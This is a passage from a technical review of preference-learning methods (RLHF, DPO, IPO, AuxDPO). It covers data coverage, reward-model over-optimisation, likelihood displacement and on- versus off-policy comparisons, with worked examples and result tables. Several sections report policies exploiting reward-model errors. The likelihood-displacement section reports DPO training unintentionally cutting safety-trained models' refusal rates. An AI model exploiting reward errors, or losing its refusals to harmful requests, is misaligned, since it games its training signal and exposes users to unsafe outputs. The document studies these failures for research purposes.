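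The theorem for RLHF also requires the policy to maximise the learned objective exactly. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, PPO fell well short of its theoretical optimum, so RLHF's theoretical advantage may not hold in practice. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports one comparison in which PPO did worse than DPO because PPO exploited errors in its reward model.

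The assumption of equal accuracy can fail too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which the reward model can only learn a constant score, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO comes arbitrarily close to the best policy. In another case, the reward model learns something useful and DPO ends up at the starting policy. Which method does better therefore depends partly on what each can represent.

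For off-distribution data, the most important assumption is that μ equals π_ref. The KL penalty keeps the policy near π_ref, but the reward model is accurate near μ. Suppose the starting model (π_ref) writes a response 10% of the time and the competitors in a public dataset (μ) write it 0.01% of the time. If RLHF doubles the response's probability to 20%, the policy is twice as likely to write it as the starting model and 2,000 times as likely as the competitors. The penalty does little to prevent this, and the reward model was unreliable on that response before RLHF began.

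Neither method can fully overcome poor coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the error of any method that learns from a fixed set of n comparisons between the starting policy's responses. In the worst case, KL(π* ‖ π) cannot fall faster than C/n, where C measures how poorly the data may cover the target. If C is ten times larger, reaching the same error therefore takes about ten times as many comparisons. If the responses come from a different model, C depends on that model's coverage instead of the starting policy's. Kim and colleagues use this bound to argue for collecting new comparisons during training.

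### When a model can score responses it has never seen

The coefficient in that lower bound measures coverage of features instead of individual responses, and it can be much smaller than the largest probability ratio. Suppose an answer's score is 2 points for accuracy plus 1 point for brevity, and the data contain answers that are accurate but long, brief but inaccurate, or neither. A reward model that adds feature values can learn the value of each feature and correctly give 3 points to an accurate, brief answer, even though the ratio for that answer is infinite. If brief answers to medical questions leave out important warnings, the score is no longer the sum of the two values, and the prediction may be badly wrong.

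Song and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons between the first 50 responses, none of which included the best response. RLHF and DPO both still raised the best response's probability. In a second simulation, 500 responses had no features in common, and the comparisons covered only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about their quality.

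*Policy Optimization in RLHF* examines whether training on more of these uncompared cases, which it calls "out-of-preference" data, helps. It tests DPO, which used only the comparisons, against two methods that learned a reward model and trained the policy on its own responses. One of these also used new prompts that had no comparisons, and it did best of the three, even when the policy already had a good set of features. This suggests that a reward model can extend what it learned from comparisons to new prompts and responses, but the experiments used small synthetic problems, and reward models for language have to generalise over far more varied text.

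### How reward models fail when the policy moves

Reinforcement learning makes reward-model errors more harmful because it searches for high scores. Suppose 1,000 poor responses each have a true score of 0, and the reward model's errors on them are random with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring one will typically get about 3.2. If a good response has a true score of 2 and the reward model scores it correctly, a policy trained to maximise the score will learn to produce the overrated poor response instead. This happens even though the errors average out to about zero across the 1,000 responses.

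The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised policies against an imperfect reward model and measured the results with a stronger one that stood in for true preferences. With enough optimisation, performance under the stronger model could fall.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that reward models became less accurate as data moved away from the training distribution, but were most overconfident on responses only slightly outside it. On very different responses, their confidence matched their accuracy well. This is a problem for RLHF because a policy that changes gradually will produce slightly unfamiliar responses first.

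Rare responses can cause errors even when the policy receives no further training. In *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025), a reward model chose among several answers sampled from a fixed language model. As the number of samples grew, they became more likely to include a correct answer, but the accuracy of the chosen answer soon levelled off. The paper suggests that larger samples include more rare wrong answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. This is a hypothesis, and larger samples also give the reward model more chances to pick an overrated answer, which would produce some of the same effect even without unfamiliar text.

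Some rewards remain accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using a language-model judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct. The paper compared these rewards with an answer key on all 25,600 answers generated during a run. Throughout 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, with no sign that the policy was exploiting the judge. But 100 steps is a short run, and correctness on questions with an answer key may be easier to judge than the quality of an essay.

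An answer key also lets the trainer check whether a high score is deserved, whereas with human preferences the trainer has to collect new judgements to find out. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking responses that get unusually high rewards but weak support from independent checks.

### Evidence from Llama 2 and RewardBench 2

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat in weekly batches, using the latest chat models to generate responses before each new round of tuning. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it did this because improving the chat model also changed the distribution of its responses, and a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without data from the new distribution.

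Meta also tested other developers' reward models on its own data. Open Assistant's reward model ranked 67.7% of pairs correctly on Anthropic's helpfulness data but only 53.8% on Meta's, and guessing would get 50% on either. Part of this gap is because Meta's comparisons were harder, since Meta's own helpfulness model also scored lower on them (63.2%) than on Anthropic's (72.0%). The datasets also had different prompts and annotation guidelines, so these results don't isolate the effect of which models wrote the responses.

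Meta kept comparisons from other models. It found no harm from mixing open-source preference data with its own, and hoped these comparisons would help the reward model generalise and prevent the policy from exploiting it. Comparisons that are old or come from other models can therefore be useful even when they don't represent the current policy well.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a reward model that does well on fixed responses is also good for training. In their benchmark, a reward model picks the best of several responses to a prompt. They then used reward models in two ways with the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers.

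In the first test, each of 113 reward models picked the best of 16 responses from the policy. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The second test used 17 reward models to train the policy with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Policies trained with PPO using reward models with moderate to high benchmark scores mostly scored about the same as the DPO version, and the best scored higher.

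The exceptions were reward models that didn't match the policy. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was trained from a different starting model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, or on different prompts from those used for PPO. Changing the starting model had the larger effect, and some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark often failed to improve the policy at all. Weakening the KL penalty did not remove the gap.

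Coverage may explain the difference between the two tests. Picking the best of 16 can make any response at most 16 times as likely as before, while PPO has no such fixed limit. But coverage doesn't explain why the reward model's starting point matters, because two reward models can learn from the same comparisons and still generalise differently. The experiment therefore shows that a mismatch can make a good reward model poor for training, but not that missing responses are the cause. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

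Earlier studies had found similar gaps. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of different quality, and that accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reported that reward-model benchmarks did not accurately predict how well the resulting policies would perform.

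### Limits that better coverage cannot remove

Comparing every response would solve the coverage problem, but the comparisons still wouldn't record how much each preference matters, which is the limitation behind Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) studies this limitation when the trainer has unlimited, error-free comparisons and can request new ones at any time.

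They describe a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering questions, such as replying directly or checking each step. Post-training teaches the model which strategy to use, but the model cannot always tell in advance which one suits a particular question. Suppose it cannot distinguish ordinary maths problems from ones with a trap:

| | Direct answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|
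| Ordinary problem (two thirds of cases) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Problem with a trap (one third) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average value | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Careful answers are better on average, but annotators prefer the direct answer in two thirds of cases. If a direct answer to a trap problem were instead worth 0.8, every comparison would have the same result, but direct answers would be better, averaging 0.93. No algorithm can distinguish these two situations using only the comparisons.

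Zhao and colleagues estimate how much this missing information can hurt a trained policy. They prove that, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, some goals exist for which the best achievable policy is better than the trained one by a factor of at least order √m, where m is the number of strategies. Going from 4 strategies to 100 raises this bound fivefold. The theorem requires far more possible questions than strategies or internal representations of questions. It describes the worst case, so the loss may be much smaller for many practical goals.

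The limit proved by Gölz and colleagues arises because users disagree, whereas this one applies even if all annotators have identical preferences. Noisy labels can help, because under the usual Bradley–Terry model the difference in value between two answers can be inferred from how often each is chosen. But Zhao and colleagues show that a large loss is still possible if the odds of a preference equal the ratio of the two values. Comparisons can then show that one answer is three times as good as another, but not whether their values are 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.009 and 0.003.

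They argue that the problem particularly affects reasoning, where checking and revising an answer is often unnecessary but occasionally prevents a serious mistake. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they selected two correct answers, one that backtracked and one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the annotator, usually preferred the answer without backtracking. Human annotators might choose differently. Because both answers were always correct, the test also left out the cases where backtracking helps most.

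A small number of numerical ratings can greatly reduce the possible loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor for any number of strategies, m, using a number of ratings that grows only as (log m)². The ratings could record how much better one answer is or flag especially bad ones. They must accurately reflect the answers' value, which may be harder for annotators than choosing between two responses.

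## What direct preference optimisation does with other models' outputs

The coverage results identify bad policies that the DPO loss permits, but they don't show whether training reaches one. That depends partly on the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step.

### The DPO gradient

For one comparison, let m be the difference between the two implicit rewards:

m = β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

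The loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference policy never changes, so its probabilities drop out of the derivative of m. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is therefore

∇loss = −β σ(−m) [ ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ]

A training step moves against this gradient, raising log π(y_w) and lowering log π(y_l) with equal weight. The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start of training, when m = 0, and about 0.05 once m reaches 3. Pairs the policy already separates well therefore have little further effect.

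The loss depends on the two responses only through m. Suppose π_ref gives the winner and the loser a probability of 20% each, and β = 0.1. A policy that gives them 50% and 5% has m = 0.23, and its loss is 0.585, down from 0.693. A policy that gives them 2% and 0.2% has the same m and the same loss, but it writes something else 97.8% of the time. Each training step also changes the probabilities of responses nobody compared, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses. The loss has no term that would correct a harmful change to them.

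### Why a lower loss can mean a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath argue that DPO's loss can improve while the win rate gets worse, partly because a fixed dataset weights responses by how often the competitors wrote them. Suppose a dataset compares only A and B, which the starting model writes equally often, and annotators prefer A 60% of the time. They prefer either one to a third response, C, about 99% of the time. With β = 1, a policy that writes A 6% of the time, B 4% and C 90% reaches the lowest possible loss, because its 3:2 ratio of A to B matches the annotators' preferences. If the starting model almost never wrote C, this policy's win rate against it is about 6%.

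Drawing new pairs from the current policy throughout training would fix the weighting, but the loss still wouldn't be a win rate. Zhang and Ranganath show this with an example in which annotators follow Bradley–Terry exactly, preferring A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60%. Each comparison pairs a response from the policy with one from the starting model, and β = 1.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate | KL from start |
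|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.693 | 50.0% | 0 |
| P | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.588 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Q | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.638 | 70.8% | 0.86 |
| R | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.860 | 77.9% | 1.52 |

P has a lower loss than Q, yet Q has a higher win rate and stays slightly closer to the starting model. So the loss isn't a combination of win rate and KL penalty either, even though DPO and RLHF have the same target.

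Policy R is more extreme, with the highest win rate and a loss worse than the starting model's. It has lowered B's probability so much more than C's that its implicit rewards imply a 99.6% probability that annotators prefer C to B, when they actually prefer B. That error greatly increases the loss but hardly affects the win rate, since R usually writes A. The DPO loss measures how accurately the implicit rewards predict annotators' choices, not how much annotators like what the policy writes.

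Zhang and Ranganath think this may explain why stopping DPO after a single pass through the data can help even without signs of overfitting.

### Truthful labels that make the policy worse

If a model could set every response's probability separately, and preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, then with enough comparisons DPO would reach the RLHF target no matter how often each pair appeared. Real models have far fewer parameters than possible responses, so how often each pair appears can affect the result. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this in an example with three responses and one parameter.

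The responses have true scores of 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is the best. The policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely.

| θ | Response 1 (score 1) | Response 2 (score 2) | Response 3 (score 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40.2% | 26.9% | 32.9% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
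| −0.2 | 26.9% | 40.2% | 32.9% | 1.07 |

The implicit reward of response 1 is βθ above that of response 3 and 2βθ above that of response 2. Suppose the data contain only comparisons between responses 1 and 3, whose true scores differ by 1. DPO matches that difference by setting θ = 1/β, which is 0.2 when β = 5, and the expected reward falls to 0.94. It falls even though response 1 is better than response 3, because this policy can make response 1 more likely only by making response 2 less likely.

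If the data contain only comparisons of responses 1 and 2, θ becomes −1/(2β) instead. At β = 2.5, θ is −0.2 and the expected reward rises to 1.07. The labels are equally accurate in both datasets.

If the data also includes the other two kinds of pair in equal shares, θ is still positive whenever comparisons of responses 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the total. The mistake lowers expected reward more when β is smaller. At β = 0.1, a common setting, training only on comparisons of responses 1 and 3 gives θ = 10, and the policy produces response 1 nearly every time. Its expected reward is about 1, whereas moving θ the other way could have brought it close to 2.

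Gopalan and colleagues explain this as a weighted projection, like the one for reward models when preferences violate Bradley–Terry. Here the preferences do follow Bradley–Terry, and it is the policy that is too limited. Its implicit rewards always have the form (βθ, −βθ, 0), give or take a constant, and no θ produces (1, 2, 0). DPO chooses the θ that minimises

Σ n_ij KL( true preference between i and j ‖ implied preference )

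where n_ij is the number of comparisons between responses i and j. As with reward models, the counts decide which errors the fit tolerates.

With accurate scores and the same one-parameter policy, RLHF would set θ to about −0.1 at β = 5, regardless of which pairs the scores were learned from, because it averages the scores over the policy's own responses. The example also satisfies global coverage, since the starting model writes every response a third of the time, so broad coverage is not enough to make DPO safe. Song and colleagues had shown that a policy can be bad despite a good loss when coverage is poor. In this example, the exact minimum of the loss is itself a bad policy.

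### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a separate adjustable number, δ, to the implicit reward of each response in the data during training. If these numbers were unrestricted, training could fit the labels by adjusting them alone, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only values of δ that would not change the policy if RLHF used them as rewards.

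In the three-response example, this restriction means that responses 1 and 2 must have the same δ. The true scores then split into two parts:

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The policy matches the first part when βθ = −0.5, so θ = −0.1 at β = 5, as in RLHF. The δ values account for the second part. The fit is now exact, so the pair counts no longer affect the answer, provided the data contain at least two of the three kinds of pair.

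The match with RLHF is generally only approximate, and the proof requires a large β to keep the policy close to where it started. For large language models, the restriction on δ also becomes a penalty that the trainer estimates from each batch.

Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. They trained one set of models on UltraFeedback, whose responses all came from other models, and the other on MMLU-Pro questions, with the right answer as the preferred response and a wrong one as the rejected response. DPO-Positive is a variant of DPO designed to stop the preferred response's probability from falling.

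| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered accuracy in several MMLU-Pro subjects, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%), while AuxDPO raised accuracy in both. UltraFeedback probably contains few of the facts that MMLU-Pro tests, so some of AuxDPO's gain may come from answering in the expected form.

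It's less clear that AuxDPO works for the reason its theory gives. If the problem is that the policy has too few adjustable parameters, the advantage over DPO should be largest when training changes only a small part of the network. Gopalan and colleagues report a significant advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter. But the method also helped when they trained every parameter, and the extra variables could help just by keeping the model from fitting individual labels too closely. Varying how often each kind of pair appears, as in the three-response example, would test the theory more directly.

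### Likelihood displacement

DPO often lowers the probability of the winning responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss falls as the gap between winner and loser grows, even though the winner becomes less likely than it was before training. Displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the winner, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

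Razin and colleagues trained small open models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and some of the lost probability went to "No" and "Never". This setup rules out conflicting examples and long responses as causes.

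The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit, the score that determines its probability, is the inner product of its vector with h. When each response in a pair is a single token, the DPO gradient moves h in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. Anything the two vectors share cancels out, and the logit rises for every token whose vector points in the remaining direction.

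For example, let the first number in each vector measure agreement and the second measure how plain the word is. Suppose "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). If training adds this difference to h and leaves the token vectors unchanged, the logit of "Never" falls by 2, the logit of "No" doesn't change and the logit of "Yes" rises by 2. A model that started with "No" at 80% and the other two at 10% each would end with "No" at 51%, "Yes" at 48% and "Never" at 1%. The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 8 to 59, so the loss has fallen.

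Razin and colleagues use the same analysis to derive a similarity measure for longer responses, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the vectors h along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the winner's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The winners' probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Similarity in wording, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement.

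Their most worrying result concerns safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each model answer every request twice, and labelled refusals as better than compliant answers. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, even though no pair ranked a compliant answer above a refusal.

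Razin and colleagues trained each model on its own responses, as in the original DPO recipe, and also on responses that a varied set of other models had written and people had labelled. With this off-policy data, the probabilities of the preferred responses rose and the refusal rate did not drop. The outside pairs may have contained clearer contrasts, so the comparison doesn't show that outside responses are better in themselves. But it does rule out the idea that on-policy data protect against displacement. Two samples from one model are often nearly alike, and this similarity causes displacement.

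Training on only the 5% of own-response pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates and raised them instead. Adding a loss term for fine-tuning on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

Discarding similar pairs may lose information about fine distinctions, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against filtering for this reason. It reports that its curriculum method, MixDPO, did better on UltraFeedback than DPO-Positive or DPO with a fine-tuning term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still described displacement as a critical problem for methods like DPO.

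DPO has improved many models even though their winners became less likely, and Razin and colleagues infer that this displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction-following. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the lack of anything in the loss that ties the pair's implicit rewards to the probability of unseen responses. It adds a term that keeps the pair's combined probability about constant. In the earlier example, where winner and loser started at 20% each, a policy that preferred the winner ten to one would then give them about 36% and 4%, rather than 2% and 0.2%.

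### Pushing down a response the model would not write

Other models' outputs cause a different problem when they are the rejected responses. The preferred and rejected responses usually diverge after a few words, and from then on training lowers the probability of the rejected response's tokens in contexts that never occur in the preferred response.

Suppose that at some point in the losing response the model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 90%, 5%, 4% and 1%. Pushing down one token lowers its logit and raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. If the next token in the losing response is the 1% one, a large step (1 unit in the logits) changes the probabilities to about 95.8%, 2.3%, 1.8% and 0.2%, so the dominant token becomes more likely and the other three less likely. If it is the 90% one, as is more likely when the model wrote the losing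 response itself, the same step gives 88.7%, 5.7%, 4.5% and 1.1%, which shifts a little probability from the dominant token to the alternatives.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis based partly on work by Ren and Sutherland, calls the first pattern the squeezing effect. It uses the effect to explain why DPO often works better with on-policy data, and why off-policy DPO can make a model repeat itself. The thesis proposes fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the rejected responses are less unlikely when DPO starts lowering their probability. In its experiments, this slowed the decline in the probability of other responses.

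Other remedies act on the push directly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens it for losers to which the model already assigns low probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to errors that grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply, and changes the optimiser to reduce it.

Removing DPO's push against losers altogether would probably be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the part of DPO that raises winners from the part that lowers losers. Lowering losers did not clearly shape behaviour on data like the training set, but later in training it did shape behaviour on unfamiliar data. The paper suggests that this may be one reason DPO generalises better than fine-tuning on winners.

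### Four combinations of own and outside responses

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, attribute DPO's difficulties to three linked effects: the loser's probability drops drastically, DPO degrades into suppressing losers, and probability disperses to unseen responses. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities rather than their logarithms. The loser's gradient is then π(y_w)/π(y_l) times as large as the winner's. If the winner has a probability of 20% and the loser 0.2%, this ratio is 100. As the loser's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the winner's approaches zero.

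Comparing changes in raw probability makes the imbalance look worse than it is, because cutting a 0.2% probability by 0.1 points halves it, while adding 0.1 points to a 20% probability hardly changes it. In log-probability, the upward push on the winner and the downward push on the loser are always equal, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size. The winner's push does weaken as the loser becomes less likely, because both pushes share the factor σ(−m), which then falls. With β = 0.1 and the winner unchanged, the loser must become a million times less likely for this factor to fall from 0.5 to 0.2. In a 100-token response, that takes only a 13% cut in the probability of each token.

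Yan and colleagues tested the idea on a toy network with four prompts and ten responses. The preferred responses' probabilities rose at first, then fell with further training as two responses absent from the data became more likely. The effects were mildest when both responses in each pair were likely from the start. However, the network trained on the same few pairs for 500 rounds, and they say the experiment exaggerates what happens in real models.

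The main experiment used MATH, a set of competition problems. For "own" responses, Baichuan2-33B answered each problem eight times and GPT-4 picked the best and worst answers. For outside responses, the winners were the dataset's written solutions and the losers came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. Baichuan2-33B and Baichuan2-13B were each trained on all four combinations of own and outside winners and losers, then tested on MATH and on SuperCLUE-Math, which was not in the training data. The scores are the percentages of answers that GPT-4 judged correct in both result and working.

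| Winners | Losers | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 25.7 | 79.5 | 6.0 | 46.3 |
| Own | Own | 29.9 | 80.2 | 7.9 | 52.8 |
| Dataset | Own | 29.2 | 72.2 | 4.8 | 47.9 |
| Own | Qwen | 28.2 | 74.8 | 4.3 | 41.2 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 28.6 | 80.2 | 3.2 | 39.5 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that mixing in any off-policy data weakens DPO, but their 33B results support a narrower claim. All four datasets improved the 33B model's MATH score, and the differences between them are small for a test of 2,000 problems. On SuperCLUE, the two mixed datasets clearly lowered the model's score, but the dataset made entirely of other models' outputs did as well as the one made entirely of the model's own.

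The 13B model shows a clearer advantage for its "own" responses, but these came from the 33B model because the smaller model couldn't write enough good ones. Yan and colleagues argue that the two models have nearly the same output distribution, but the 13B model gave those answers an average log probability of about −0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 for the 33B model. The 13B model's best result therefore came from off-policy data written by a stronger related model. The four datasets also differ in the quality of the winners and in how sharply the pairs contrast, not just in who wrote them.

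The changes in probability are at least as informative as the scores. For the 33B model, the average log probabilities per token before and after training were as follows.

| Winners | Losers | Winners, before → after | Losers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 |
| Dataset | Own | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 |
| Own | Qwen | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 |
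| Dataset | Qwen | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 |

The winners became less likely only when both responses were the model's own, and that dataset gave the best results. The 13B model shows the same pattern. A fall in the winners' likelihood therefore can't explain why outside data did worse here. Yan and colleagues point instead to the losers, whose likelihood fell most slowly when both responses were the model's own. But in the two datasets with written solutions as winners, the losers' likelihood fell by almost the same amount, 0.073 and 0.078, even though the SuperCLUE scores were eight points apart. Flex-DPO, the variant they designed to slow the losers' fall, raised the MATH score only from 29.9 to 30.1.

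### Whether unlikely winners stop the gradient

Some papers make the stronger claim that DPO can't learn from outside data when the starting model would almost never write the winner. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this claim in *P²-DPO* to argue for on-policy data when training models that answer questions about images. They reason that as π_ref(y_w|x), the denominator in the winner's implicit reward, approaches zero, the reward goes to infinity, so σ(−m) goes to zero and the gradient vanishes.

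At the start of DPO, π and π_ref are the same model, so the ratio π/π_ref is 1 for every response. A low π_ref doesn't make the ratio large, because π is equally low. A winner with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ has an implicit reward of zero, just like one with a probability of 10%, and the gradient's σ(−m) factor is 0.5 for both. The rest of the gradient doesn't vanish for unlikely tokens either. The derivative of a token's log probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, so it is close to 1 for an unlikely token and close to 0 for one the model was already almost certain to write.

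Yan and colleagues' measurements agree with this. The dataset's solutions were much less likely under the 33B model than its own answers, and their probability rose more than that of any other winners. When they were paired with the model's own losers, their typical per-token probability rose from about 24% to 28%, while that of the model's own winners barely changed.

Later in training, DPO can nearly stop updating on a pair while the winner is still extremely unlikely, because σ(−m) depends on how far the ratio has moved. With β = 0.1 and the loser unchanged, σ(−m) falls to 0.01 once the winner is about 10²⁰ times as likely as it was. A winner that started at 10⁻⁵⁰ has then reached only 10⁻³⁰, and the model will still never write it. Similarly, at the average rates above, a 100-token solution from the dataset went from roughly 10⁻⁶² to 10⁻⁵⁵, a gain of several million times that makes no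 direct difference to what the model produces. Any benefit has to come from the updates' effect on other responses, such as the model's own answers that use similar steps.

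## Experiments on whose outputs to compare

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a model learns more from comparing its own responses or other models' responses. The results are hard to interpret partly because changing the source of the responses usually changes other things too. A stronger model writes better responses, a pool of many models writes more varied ones, and responses from two different models tend to differ more in quality than two samples from one model. Swapping one dataset for another therefore rarely shows which of these changes affected the result.

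### The same loss with two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the IPO loss fixed and changed only the source of the responses in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Both responses in each pair came from a fixed dataset in the offline runs and were sampled from the current policy at every step in the online runs. The prompts came from OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and Chatbot Arena.

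Online training used no extra human labels. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every pair in the datasets in place of human annotators, and the offline policies trained directly on these pairs. For the online runs, a smaller preference model, the same size as the policy (770 million parameters), trained on the same pairs and then labelled the policy's new responses. All the preference information used in the online runs therefore came from the offline data.

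The large preference model also judged the results, comparing each policy's responses with those of a strong baseline on 2,048 prompts. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Poor tuning of the offline runs probably does not explain the gap, since Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths offline but only one setting online. The online runs used more compute, and the comparison does not account for this.

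### Five possible explanations

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because its data cover a wider range of responses. They saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. Without shuffling, this would repeat the online run exactly. With shuffling, the policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. The responses were identical in both runs, so the difference must come from when the policy was trained on them. A response that the policy would write at step 3,000 is off-policy at step 10. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that nearly on-policy data are good enough.

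Better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues generated both responses in every pair with the final online policy, which had a high win rate. Policies trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. They say existing theory fails to predict this, because the trained policy ends up far worse than the model that generated its data. But the IPO target reweights the starting model's responses, so the theory doesn't imply that a policy trained on a better model's responses will match that model.

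Another possibility was that offline policies are bad at classifying responses. A policy can be used as a classifier by selecting the response in each pair with the higher implicit reward. Offline policies classified 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies got slightly under 50%. Yet the online policies wrote better responses, and accuracy correlated little with win rate among the offline runs. The separate preference models were more accurate than the policies, reaching 70–90% on their training data, which may be part of the reason online training works.

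Likelihood displacement helps explain how a policy can classify responses well without writing good ones. The offline policies made the winning responses less likely, but presumably made the losing ones even less likely, which gives the right classification without making good responses more common. An online policy trains on pairs that change as it does, so it isn't trained to classify the dataset's pairs.

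To test whether the contrast between winner and loser explained online training's advantage, Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with fine-tuning on winners. Online training stayed ahead except on Chatbot Arena, where the two were about equal. With this loss, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The timing of the responses mattered for IPO, but fine-tuning on winners seemed to need only the right set of responses.

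The gap between online and offline training shrank only slowly with larger policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data shrank faster on two of the three tasks tested. For larger models, the range of responses may therefore matter more and their timing less. This makes it hard to extend the shuffling result to today's models, many of which are far larger than any in this study.

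Tang and colleagues then varied the source of the offline pairs, comparing the original dataset with pairs from the starting model and from the online policy at two stages of its training.

| Writers of the two responses | Written by or close to the starting model | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | Hard to beat |
| Starting model and step 800 | One | About as good as the original dataset |
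| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Neither | Worse |
| Step 4,000, twice | Neither | Worse |

The original dataset counts as close to the starting model because the team had fine-tuned that model on all the responses in the dataset. Pairs from steps 800 and 4,000 differ more in quality than two samples from step 4,000, but the larger gap didn't help. Having at least one response that the starting model might plausibly have written did help. When the model is unlikely to write either response, any benefit has to come from generalisation.

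### When the best responses are rare

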